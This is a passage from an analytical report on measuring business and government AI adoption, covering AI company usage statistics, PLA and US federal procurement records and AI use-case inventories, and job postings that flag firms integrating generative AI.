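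The ten most common tasks' share of API traffic rose from 28 to 33 percent, mostly before November. Correcting software errors alone accounted for one in ten records in November. The rising concentration could mean that firms were converging on a few proven uses. In January, Anthropic interpreted it as a sign that the most valuable applications were still producing outsized value.

The concentration figure also depends on how software divides up its work. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. Anthropic thinks this is why concentration stayed roughly flat between November and February despite the influx of coding. A redesign of Claude Code could therefore change the figure even if customers' behavior stayed the same.

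For early warning, the most useful part of the March edition may be a small search for new uses. Anthropic looked for O*NET tasks that appeared at least 300 times in the February sample and had at least doubled since November. That threshold is 0.03 percent of the million-transcript sample, so the search can detect a use long before it affects any headline figure. Anthropic highlighted tasks in sales outreach (researching potential customers and writing cold emails) and automated trading (watching markets and proposing investments). A doubling between two separate weeks might still come from one large customer starting a project. Publishing the number of accounts alongside the number of transcripts would show whether it did.

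### Did automation really fall?

The trade publication PPC Land attributed the sharp fall in API automation between November and February to a shift in how workflows are classified. Anthropic gives no cause in the main text of its report. The fall could also mean that businesses had begun to supervise the model more closely, but that would be surprising just after Anthropic had released a stronger one, and Anthropic describes API workflows in the same report as far more likely to run with little human involvement.

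The growth of Claude Code could have caused such a shift. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a payment page. The program calls the model forty times to read files, propose a change, run a test, read the error message and try again. A record from the middle of that sequence contains an earlier attempt and a request to improve it, which looks like a person revising a draft with the model's help. The classifier might well label it augmentation, even though the programmer delegated the whole job. The two categories are hard to tell apart in any case, because Anthropic counts "task iteration" as augmentation and "feedback loops" as automation.

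Evidence from June 2026 fits this explanation. Anthropic found that the median chat session that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in Anthropic's chat products on a five-point scale of model autonomy.

If Claude Code did cause the fall in measured automation, users were probably delegating more than before. Publishing the automated share with and without Claude Code would test this explanation. For now, the 77 percent figure describes August 2025 and is a poor basis for inferring a trend.

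### From one week to every day

Every edition before June 2026 drew on seven-day samples, which are weak evidence of a trend. The February week overlapped with the release of Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and with the winter break for students in some countries. Coursework dropped from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations between November and February. Anthropic found that the drop was 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break and 5 points where term was under way.

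The June edition introduced continuous sampling, which takes a slice of conversations every day. Tax season shows how much this helps to date a change. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, stayed about as common on the 15th, the American filing deadline, and dropped sharply on the 16th. If a vendor switched on a feature overnight for a few hundred firms, a daily series could show an equally sudden rise, but usage would stay at the higher level.

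However, Anthropic publishes the API data only by month. If the insurer's vendor sent out its update on 16 March, the March figure would include about half the effect and the April figure all of it, so a sudden switch would look like a rise over two months.

The June edition also adds a classifier that sorts Claude's output into more than 30 kinds, such as email drafts, database queries and translations. For API traffic, this might give a better idea of where the text ends up than a list of occupational tasks does.

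Publication is slower than for BTOS. The November data took eight weeks to come out and the February data nearly six.

### OpenAI's study of organisations

Chatterji and colleagues count organisations rather than transcripts, the unit used in the Anthropic Economic Index, so their study is easier to compare with the business surveys. They tracked the weekly activity of customers that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026, and recorded weeks without activity as zeros. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI, which paid the other two, both academics, as contractors. Automated systems classified the messages, and no researcher read individual ones.

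The analysis of workers covered 17.4 million messages from the 1,764 organisations that had usable job titles and an active workspace six months after adoption. Task labels were available for 973 of these organisations and 8.7 million messages. Matching customers to the accounts of American public companies provided usage data for 417 companies, to compare with 11,784 that had no ChatGPT Enterprise account. The share of companies with usage data, about 3 percent, is not an adoption rate, because OpenAI included only a random sample of its matched customers to protect commercially sensitive information.

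Adopters were much larger than the other public companies, with a median of 2,934 employees against 424. Among adopters, though, the larger companies used the product less per employee. Weighting adoption by employment, as the Census economists did, therefore calls for caution, because it treats a large adopter as though its whole workforce had adopted.

The study also found that early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer. This matters when choosing who should answer a survey, because an executive who answers for the firm is often describing a tool that junior colleagues use more.

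### Half the growth came from existing customers

Output tokens across all ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose roughly sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025.

These two numbers are enough to divide the growth between old and new customers. Set total use in June 2025 at 1, all of it by organisations that had adopted by then. By March 2026 the total was 7, of which those same organisations produced 4 and newcomers produced 3. The existing customers' share of the growth was therefore

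(4 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 3/6 = 1/2.

More generally, if total use grows by a factor *G* and use among existing adopters grows by a factor *g*, existing adopters account for (*g* − 1)/(*G* − 1) of the growth. Both inputs are rounded, so the share is approximate. If total use grew by a factor of 6.5 to 7.5 and existing customers' use by a factor of 3.7 to 4, the share is between 42 and 55 percent, so "about half" is a fair summary.

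A yes-or-no measure misses that half. An organisation that adopted in 2024 counts as one adopter in both June 2025 and March 2026, even if its employees get four times as much text out of the model by the second date. The adoption rates from BTOS and Ramp both have this defect. It will get worse as fewer firms remain to adopt, because *G* will approach *g* and the existing adopters' share of growth will approach one. The adoption curve could then be almost flat while use was still multiplying.

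Token counts measure text rather than work. A new model that wrote answers twice as long would double the count even if employees did nothing differently. This possibility is worth taking seriously because use accelerated in early 2026 in every group of customers at once, whether they had joined in early 2024 or more than a year later. If the acceleration had come from each firm gradually learning to use the tool, use among customers who joined earlier would have sped up sooner.

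Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers broadly. The cause could be a better model or one that writes longer responses. The researchers also counted messages, and repeating the decomposition with messages instead of tokens would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Routing services and office software

Some companies hold usage records for models they did not develop. A *routing service* passes requests from a customer's program to whichever of many models the customer has chosen, so one account covers models from competing developers. When a customer switches from one developer's model to another's, the router has a record of the switch, while one developer has a record of losing a customer and the other of gaining one. The router's logs can also cover open-weight models that someone else hosts.

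Ramp estimated open-weight use from payments to model routers. The routers' own logs could replace that estimate with a count, but the logs leave out every firm that buys directly from a developer. Firms that choose a router are also probably more inclined than most to experiment with different models.

Economists already use API data to study demand for models across applications. Chatterji and colleagues cite 2025 work by Fradkin and by Demirer and colleagues.

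Microsoft sells both the office software and the AI assistant inside it, Microsoft 365 Copilot, so its records can show which customers use the assistant and for what. Counts and colleagues (2026) used these records to study what people do with Copilot at work and how the mix of tasks differs between occupations and industries. Microsoft's earlier estimate for 147 economies counted people rather than firms.

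The Copilot data are probably the closest thing to a vendor's view of embedded features. Still, Copilot has a name and its own marketing, so most customers presumably know when they have it. The vendor in the insurance example has equivalent records for a feature that hardly anyone has noticed, but a small software company has little reason to publish a study of them.

### Use that the logs miss

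Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI use "non-adopters" to mean public companies that they couldn't match to a ChatGPT Enterprise account. The label "does not imply that they use no AI products", since these companies might use Claude, or their staff might use ChatGPT outside an enterprise workspace. The researchers removed companies that they knew were buying other OpenAI products, such as ChatGPT Business, but they couldn't remove competitors' customers. Chatterji and colleagues note that if those customers also tend to be large and rich, the true differences between users and non-users of AI are greater than the measured ones.

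Adding up several providers' figures wouldn't solve this, because a firm that uses three providers would be counted three times. Correcting for that would require matching customer lists, which competitors are unlikely to share.

A provider's statistics may not cover all the use of its own models. Anthropic's API figures include only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they omit Claude traffic through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex, two cloud services that sell access to models. A company that already keeps its data with Amazon or Google has good reasons to buy AI there too. The missing traffic may therefore come disproportionately from large, established firms, whose unannounced integrations would affect the most people.

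Software vendors cause a bigger distortion, because each one appears in the logs as a single customer. Suppose each of the two hundred insurers in the example has 600 claims handlers, and each handler opens 40 files a day. The vendor's servers would send the AI company 4.8 million requests a day from one account. That traffic would be hard to overlook in a count of tokens, but it would add at most one to a count of customers, and nothing if the vendor already had an account.

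Privacy rules might then keep the subject out of the published figures. If Anthropic applied the Claude.ai minimum of 250 accounts to API data, it would exclude a group of transcripts about insurance claims that all came from this vendor, because the vendor counts as one account. The rule is reasonable for protecting individuals, but it makes it hard to detect a feature that one company has switched on for many others. A provider could address this by asking its largest API customers how many businesses they serve and publishing the totals by industry.

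A decline in requests is also hard to interpret, because providers' logs do not include self-hosted models. If a company replaces an API with an open-weight model that it runs itself, its requests stop, just as they would if it had stopped using AI.

Finally, the providers decide what to publish. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that a handful of AI companies hold the data on real use, and that they often publish analyses of their own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a pilot run by Anthropic, three outside groups designed studies and analyzed the data that Anthropic collected for them.

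This lets the few outside groups that get access choose the question. Forecasters instead need the same figure, defined the same way, every month. Neither company has promised that, and either could stop publishing a series just when the results became unwelcome.

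## Government procurement records and AI inventories

Governments are less free than AI companies to stop publishing. Procurement rules require many of them to advertise contracts, and American law also requires federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. Procurement notices are among the best public evidence of how the Chinese military is adopting AI. The American inventories cover civilian agencies and are supposed to include AI that a vendor has built into other software.

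### From request to delivery

A public purchase usually begins with a request for proposals, or tender, in which a government body describes what it wants and invites suppliers to bid. After choosing a supplier, it publishes an award notice with the supplier's name and often the price. The supplier then delivers the system, and the buyer's staff may or may not use it. Delivery and use rarely produce a public document.

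A procurement request shows only what the buyer intended. In November 2024, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives. In an investigation published in the Taipei Times, Reuters journalists could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. Tenders can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of acceptable bids or a cut in the buyer's budget.

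An award is stronger evidence than a request because a named supplier now has a contract. It still doesn't show use, since the supplier may deliver late or the buyer may never use the product. Award notices tend to describe the technology in less detail than requests, which must give bidders a specification. A monitor who matches a request to its award can therefore learn both what the buyer wanted and who agreed to provide it.

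Procurement requests can also suggest when to look for a system in use. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. According to CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”*, most had fairly small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. A request published in March might lead to a working system by September. CSET interprets these budgets and timelines as signs of experiments and prototypes, so many of the systems may never have gone beyond a trial.

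### How CSET found 2,857 awards

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The three CSET researchers first searched procurement documents for a long list of Chinese keywords, such as "neural network" and "robot". They then checked each project's title against two more lists, one of terms that counted towards AI, such as "machine translation", and one of terms that counted against it, such as "hospital", "canteen" and "drone, battery". Separately, they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify whether the purchase fitted a written definition of an AI-related award. The researchers accepted the result when the keywords and the model agreed, and a person read the notice and decided when they didn't.

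This procedure saves much reading, but nobody reviews a notice that the keywords and the model both get wrong. One keyword is "Intelligent Platform Management Interface", a standard for managing servers remotely that has nothing to do with AI. "Server" is on the list of titles that count towards AI. The definition also includes hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI systems, which, read leniently, could cover almost any powerful computer. A routine server purchase could therefore pass both tests. The 2,857 awards are best understood as purchases that plausibly involve AI, excluding medical systems and everything classified.

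McFaul and colleagues used company registers and suppliers' own websites to research the 439 suppliers that had won at least two contracts. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent company, which reduced the number to 338. They then sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that don't report any state ownership.

Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations were nontraditional vendors, and two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards were state-owned enterprises or research institutions linked to the defence sector. The classification also depends on what companies choose to put on their websites, and McFaul and colleagues think many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have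 indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The contracts were mostly small. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a price, for a total of $535.5 million and an average of about $256,000. This fits CSET's impression of a military trying many things cheaply.

Trends are harder to establish from the data. A batch of notices from January to April 2023 is missing, so only the last eight months of each year are comparable. The number of AI-related awards in those months rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent (the report gives 16 percent, apparently by mistake). Their total value rose by 12.5 percent. Without the total number of notices the PLA published in each period, one can't tell whether AI's share of military purchasing grew or the PLA simply published more notices.

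### Tenders that name DeepSeek

From 2025, some PLA requests specified which AI model the supplier should use. McFaul and Bresnick describe several in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province requested a cybersecurity training system that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" functions. In May, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls, to run a DeepSeek model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In August, another unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison.

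Cheung and Lau (2025) searched for such requests more systematically in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. They found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its computing equipment mainly around Huawei chips.

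Jamestown gave Reuters the study before publication, and the journalists separately reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. They saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. They couldn't verify all of Jamestown's tenders or confirm Cheung's finding that the PLA had turned more often to contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware, although they did find demand for Huawei chips. They also couldn't establish whether suppliers had built all the products. This evidence supports the conclusion that at least several parts of the PLA wanted DeepSeek in 2025 and said so in writing. McFaul and Bresnick, who have read thousands of these documents, likewise say that they can't make comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI.

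Even so, surveys, payment data and usage logs would all miss the PLA's use of DeepSeek's models, because the models are open-weight and the PLA doesn't answer business surveys. A tender may be the only public trace of some of these systems, and it can appear quickly. The Anhui request came within about two months of the launch that made DeepSeek famous.

### Fifty notices among 4.5 million

Cheung and Lau mention that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. That makes about 4.5 million over six months. Finding a few dozen relevant ones among them is difficult even for a very accurate filter.

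Suppose a monitor uses software that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of irrelevant notices. It will produce 4.5 million × 0.001 = 4,500 false positives in six months. If there are 50 real DeepSeek notices and the software finds all of them, the monitor gets 4,550 hits, of which about 1.1 percent are real. In general, the share of hits that are real is

*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(*N* − *r*)),

where *N* is the number of notices, *r* the number of real cases, *s* the share of real cases that the software finds and *f* the share of irrelevant notices that it wrongly flags. For half of the hits to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one irrelevant notice in 90,000. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact volume. If the platform posted only a tenth as many notices, there would still be 450 false positives.

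The false positives also hide trends. If the number of real notices doubled from 50 to 100, the total would rise from 4,550 to 4,600. That increase of 50 is smaller than the ordinary variation in a count of 4,500 random errors, which is typically about √4,500, or 67, from one period to the next. The errors are probably less random than this, since suppliers and buyers copy each other's phrases, and a fashionable phrase could produce hundreds of false positives at once.

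Searching for an exact name avoids most of the problem, because hardly anything else is called DeepSeek. This is presumably why a small team could find dozens of relevant documents on such a large platform. But an exact search misses a request for "a domestically produced large model", even if the contractor then installs DeepSeek.

A second check can make a broader search usable. If it wrongly passes one in a hundred of the 4,500 false positives, 45 remain alongside the 50 real notices. But it has to make different mistakes from the first check. A language model that reads the same title and is misled by the same word "intelligent" adds little. People are slower but more reliable here, and one person could review all 4,550 notices, at two minutes each, in about four working weeks.

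### The American inventory

A 2020 executive order required US civilian agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the reporting rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. The reporting form has fields for the system's purpose, its stage of development, the vendor's name and the date when the system went into operation or began as a pilot.

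Federal agencies must list AI that is "embedded within other systems or applications", and AI that another organisation bought or developed for them. None of the surveys or payment records covers embedded features so directly. If the insurer with the new claim summaries were a federal agency, it would have to report them, but they would appear in its inventory only if someone there had read the update notes.

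Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services had the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425. The total includes systems not in use, because agencies must also list projects still in development and those they have retired since the previous inventory. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 that agencies had deployed or were piloting, about half of the total.

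Some listings also name the product. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 use cases and Anthropic's Claude in 25, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services. These counts can't show which product staff use more, because one entry might cover ten people or ten thousand.

The lag between a system's deployment and its listing varies from a few weeks to more than a year. A 43-day government shutdown pushed the deadline for agencies to publish their 2025 inventories from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026, and OMB's combined file followed in April. A system that an agency switched on in January 2025 could therefore go unlisted for a year. The start dates in the inventories allow a researcher to reconstruct when adoption happened. This is too late for early warning, but it could help check whether a faster source, such as job advertisements, gave a correct signal at the time.

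### Why the growth was 105 percent, or 69

Government Executive reports that the inventory grew 105 percent from 2024 to 2025, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth at nearly 70 percent. Both use the same 2025 total but different 2024 figures.

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, the day after submissions were due. FedScoop reported that several agencies had missed the deadline. By 23 January, the updated *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 use cases from 41 agencies. The four late agencies, absent from the first version, account for all 376 added cases: the Department of Justice (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16).

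The 105 percent figure therefore compares a year that includes the Department of Justice with one that doesn't. The 69 percent figure correctly measures growth in reported uses, but it too overstates growth in actual use. NASA's reported use cases rose from 18 to 425, and a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that this came from changes in reporting, such as the inclusion of research projects, rather than a major change in how much AI the agency used.

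| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Complete 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Complete 2024 count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

The 51 percent is the best starting point for a forecaster, though other agencies may also have changed their reporting. NASA's reporting had already changed in the opposite direction. NASA had 390 use cases in an audit of the 2022 inventories, the most of any agency, according to Federal News Network. A chart of its reported AI uses would show a sharp fall and then a sharp rise, though only the treatment of research may have changed.

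Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports nearly the same growth, 69 percent, but counts only 41 agencies with individual use cases in 2025. The other 15 of the 56 presumably reported using either no AI or only common commercial products.

### Copilot at a small agency

OMB considered it impractical to require a separate entry for every use of AI in ordinary office software, so it listed twenty common uses that agencies could report collectively, such as transcribing meetings, sorting email, generating code and booking travel. An agency must still list a use individually if it is "high-impact", which broadly means that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences.

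The *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) from the US International Trade Commission, a small agency that investigates imports, consists of a single table with eleven of the twenty common uses. Nine of them list Microsoft 365 Copilot as the product, in one case together with Teams. The other two list Meltwater, for selecting news articles, and SAP Concur, for booking travel. In every row the estimated number of licences or users is "1-100".

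The OMB form provides a surprisingly good record of unannounced integration. A general question about AI would probably miss a travel-booking system, but the form includes a question about travel booking, so someone has to check. The European survey's list of technologies seems to help in the same way.

The table shows almost nothing about how much the tools are used, however. If the number of people using Copilot for email rose from two to ninety, the entry would still be "1-100". The agency also adds nothing to the headline count, because it found no uses that it had to list individually. Larger deployments can be just as hard to find in that count. An OMB official said in April that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had made an AI chatbot available to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. These deployments may well have affected more federal workers than most of the 3,611 entries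 put together.

### Who is exempt

The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. It also leaves out basic and applied research, unless the agency is developing an application for its own use or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. Agencies may withhold other entries from the public if the law permits, but under OMB's guidance they can't withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment. Brookings notes that the inventory doesn't include AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme.

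The Defense Department keeps its own count of AI use cases. It had 378 in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Health and Human Services reported more, though it is a much smaller department. It seems unlikely that the military uses less AI than the health department, so the two are probably counting different things. A single military "use case" could be as large as Maven, the system that identifies objects in images and video for commanders.

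### What the auditors found

The early inventories were often incomplete or inaccurate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined those of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which only about 200 were in operation. Only five agencies had provided comprehensive information for every use. The other fifteen had gaps or errors, such as a missing stage of development. Two had listed systems that they later decided weren't AI. Federal News Network adds that the auditors found duplicates, and that agencies had made 888 uses public and withheld 353.

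Duplicates and systems that aren't AI inflate the total, while withheld uses reduce the public total by more than a quarter. These errors matter less when comparing broad categories at the same agencies. For *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO asked 11 agencies to confirm which of their listed uses involved generative AI. The number of generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all other uses rose from 539 to 828. A few duplicates can't explain a ninefold increase, and the agencies had checked the classification themselves, but better reporting could account for part of the increase. GAO claimed only that the data were reliable enough for a general overview.

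Agencies' reporting in their AI inventories has improved, but unevenly. In 2024 GAO found gaps in the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 inventory. In February 2026 it found that the department's latest inventory had the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), although the entries contained little about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. Brookings found that across the government, over 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information. Most of the 2025 entries also lacked details of how the agency had obtained or developed the system, details that would show whether it was bought or built in-house.

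Missing identifiers make it hard to track a system from one year to the next. OMB's rules give each use case an ID, but some agencies don't maintain theirs. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which worked for just over 1,000. When an entry disappears, it can be impossible to tell whether the agency stopped using the system, renamed it or decided not to list it. The FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a service that can identify faces, was in the Justice Department's 2023 inventory but not its 2024 one.

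### Purchases that leave no notice

Nearly all private purchases are missing from these records. Airbnb didn't publish a tender before adapting Qwen, nor did the insurer's vendor before connecting its software to an AI company's API. Government records can show that a model is good enough for a demanding buyer, and sometimes that a supplier is selling it, but they can't support an estimate for the whole economy.

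Even within government, procurement notices can miss AI features embedded in other software. If the insurer in the example were a public fund for injured workers, its award notice would be nine years old and would describe claims software without mentioning AI. The vendor's March update would fall under the existing contract. An AI inventory can include such a feature, but the inventory's accuracy depends on what the vendor tells the agency.

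*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 completed "FactSheets" and drew on interviews with 19 people who write or read them. FactSheets are forms with 23 open questions about an AI product that vendors fill in for American state and local governments. Governments wanted to use the forms to check products before purchase, while vendors often regarded them as marketing or as a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need. An official who has only such a form may be unable to name the model inside a product, even if the agency fills in its inventory honestly.

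Public Chinese procurement notices can miss follow-on orders as well as classified work. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well in a public tender can gain access to contracts that are open only to invited bidders or that the PLA doesn't publish. A successful trial may therefore be followed by a larger order that outsiders never find. If public requests for DeepSeek systems declined next year, the PLA might have lost interest, or it might have finished experimenting and started buying in private. A forecaster would need another source before treating the decline as evidence of lost interest.

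Governments may also stop publishing these records. The PLA could close its platform to foreign readers because CSET and Jamestown have drawn attention to it. But that would make it harder to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, which can't bid on work they don't know about. CSET thinks the PLA makes its requests so explicit because it wants to reach those companies. In the United States, agencies are more likely to publish less detail than to stop publishing. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its safeguards more fully in 2024 than in 2025.

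Finally, the terms used for AI in procurement records change over time. CSET's main keyword list for 2023 and 2024 includes PanGu, the name of Huawei's AI models, but neither DeepSeek nor Qwen. Applied to 2025 records, the list would still find a request for a DeepSeek "large model", because it includes that general term, but it would miss a request that gave only the product's name. Since Executive Order 14434, searches of American records also have to allow for "Super Intelligence". A monitor who adds new terms should also run the updated list on older documents, or the extra hits will look like growth.

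A detailed procurement notice can identify the model, the buyer and the purpose. A PLA unit that wanted DeepSeek for flight-path analysis disclosed all three in one notice before it had the system. By comparison, Ramp's payment data can identify a vendor but not how the customer uses the product, and Anthropic's published statistics describe tasks without identifying customers.

The American inventory can also record when use ends, which a purchase notice can't. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Under OMB's 2025 rules, an agency that discontinues a listed use must report it as retired in the following inventory. If the agencies obeyed the order and OMB keeps the rule, that inventory should list the 25 Claude entries as retired.

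## Job postings

Private firms seldom publish tenders, but they do advertise jobs. A bank that wants to connect a language model to its loan files may need to hire someone who can do it, and may start looking months before the system works. The job posting is dated, names the employer and often describes the planned work, so it can reveal an integration that the firm never announces. Postings don't reveal every integration, though, because many firms adopt AI without hiring anyone for it.

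### From advertisements to a list of adopters

Much of the American research relies on Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass, a company that collects job advertisements from more than 220,000 job boards and company websites. The Dallas Fed says this lets economists follow demand for labour almost in real time. But the data cover only the kinds of job that employers usually advertise online, so they underrepresent farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services.

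The same vacancy can appear on the employer's site and on several job boards, so analysts have to merge the copies before counting vacancies. If employers repost AI jobs more widely than other jobs, any remaining copies will exaggerate AI's share of vacancies.

Staffing agencies are also a problem, because they advertise on behalf of other firms. *Organizational Technology Ladders* drops them, along with internships and part-time jobs. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used data from another company, Revelio Labs, and removed the 1 percent of firms with the most advertisements per hire, after finding that many of these firms were recruiting for someone else.

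The simplest way to find AI jobs is to search for keywords. Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, searched seven million advertisements from 595 American public companies for terms such as "prompt engineering" and the names of tools such as ChatGPT. A language model can also consider context, but AI jobs are so rare that, as with procurement notices, even a very accurate model could produce more false positives than true ones. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) trained its classifier on a balanced set of examples because of this rarity. That helps the classifier learn what an AI job looks like, but it must still reject a huge number of ordinary jobs.

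Researchers need to separate jobs that build AI systems from jobs that use them. A firm advertising for an engineer to connect a model to its customer database probably hasn't built the connection yet, so the posting may appear before use begins. If the firm wants a marketer with ChatGPT experience, its marketing department probably uses ChatGPT already. According to Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market*, 51 percent of AI postings are for jobs outside IT and computer science, up from 39 percent in 2019, so a simple count of AI jobs has probably become a worse early sign of adoption.

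The last step is to group the results by firm. One can calculate AI's share of each firm's advertisements, or flag any firm that has posted at least one AI job. The second method is simpler but depends heavily on the size of the firm. If each advertisement has a probability *p* of mentioning AI, a firm with *n* advertisements has a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

of being flagged. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, the average firm posted 194 advertisements in a year, and about 0.1 percent of advertisements mentioned generative AI. At that rate, a firm with 194 advertisements has an 18 percent chance of being flagged. A firm with ten has a 1 percent chance, and a firm with a thousand has a 63 percent chance, even if all three use AI equally.

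### Dating adoption by the first "integrator" job

Economists were studying AI vacancies well before ChatGPT. Acemoglu and co-authors used Burning Glass advertisements from 2010 to 2018 to identify workplaces whose tasks were suited to AI. According to the summary in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), these workplaces cut hiring for non-AI jobs, but there was no visible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Babina and co-authors combined advertisements with online résumés to measure how much firms invested in AI in the 2010s. They found that the investing firms grew faster in sales, employment and innovation, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger. In those years a firm that wanted AI often had to hire specialists to build it, so vacancies were probably a better proxy for AI adoption than they are now that anyone can buy a subscription.

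Hosseini and Lichtinger adapted the method to generative AI by looking for "GenAI integrators", workers whose job is to build generative AI into a firm's operations. Earlier research on robots similarly used the presence of companies that install and program robots as a proxy for robot use in the surrounding area.

| Stage | Number remaining | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements since September 2021 | 198,773,384 | 100% |
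| Contain at least one generative AI keyword | 603,152 | 0.30% |
| Classified as integrator jobs by a language model | 131,845 | 0.066% |
| Firms with at least one integrator job, by March 2025 | 10,433 of 281,111 | 3.71% |

The keywords included "Copilot", "large language model" and "vector database". A small Llama model then classified each advertisement containing a keyword by whether the job involved building AI systems, using AI tools, both or neither. Its instructions excluded research on new models, data labelling and developer jobs at AI companies. For example, it accepted a job whose duties included integrating AI models into existing systems, but rejected a customer-service job at a recruitment-software company that mentioned generative AI only when describing the company. It rejected 78 percent of the advertisements found by keyword. Its instructions also included "Prefer 1 when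 signals appear", where 1 means yes, so it may have accepted some doubtful cases.

A firm's adoption date is the date it first posted an integrator job. Before 2023, about 30 firms a month posted their first one. The number reached 456 in August 2023, stayed around 400 a month through 2024 and rose to 574 in March 2025. The early figure can be used to roughly estimate the error rate. Even if all 30 firms a month were counted by mistake, and that number stayed the same, they would make up only 7.5 percent of the 400 firms a month in 2024. Mistakes could account for a larger share only if they became more common as employers began mentioning AI in more of their postings.

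The 10,433 flagged firms employ 16 percent of the workers in the sample. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at the other firms, as expected from a method that gives large firms more chances to be flagged. Hosseini and Lichtinger left out the very largest firms, about 800 in all, to keep a few of them from dominating the results. The method therefore hasn't been applied to the employers whose adoption would affect the most people.

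To check the flag, they searched 18.3 million job descriptions that workers had written on their own LinkedIn profiles. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share that mentioned generative AI terms rose by about 3.5 percentage points at flagged firms and by about 0.7 points at the others. So the flag identifies a group of firms where more people work with AI, although it could still be wrong about any particular firm. The keywords look less reliable, because 2.9 percent of descriptions at flagged firms already contained one in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Some workers may have added the terms later to descriptions of jobs they already held in 2021, but some of the terms probably also had other meanings.

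Hosseini and Lichtinger also used profiles to find firms that had never advertised for integration work. Adding every firm with at least one worker who described doing such work raised the total from 10,433 to 38,441, or 13.6 percent of the sample. Advertisements had identified only 27 percent of the firms on the combined list. They probably identified an even smaller share of all firms doing integration work, because only about 42 percent of the jobs on LinkedIn profiles have a description to search.

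### Postings and earnings calls

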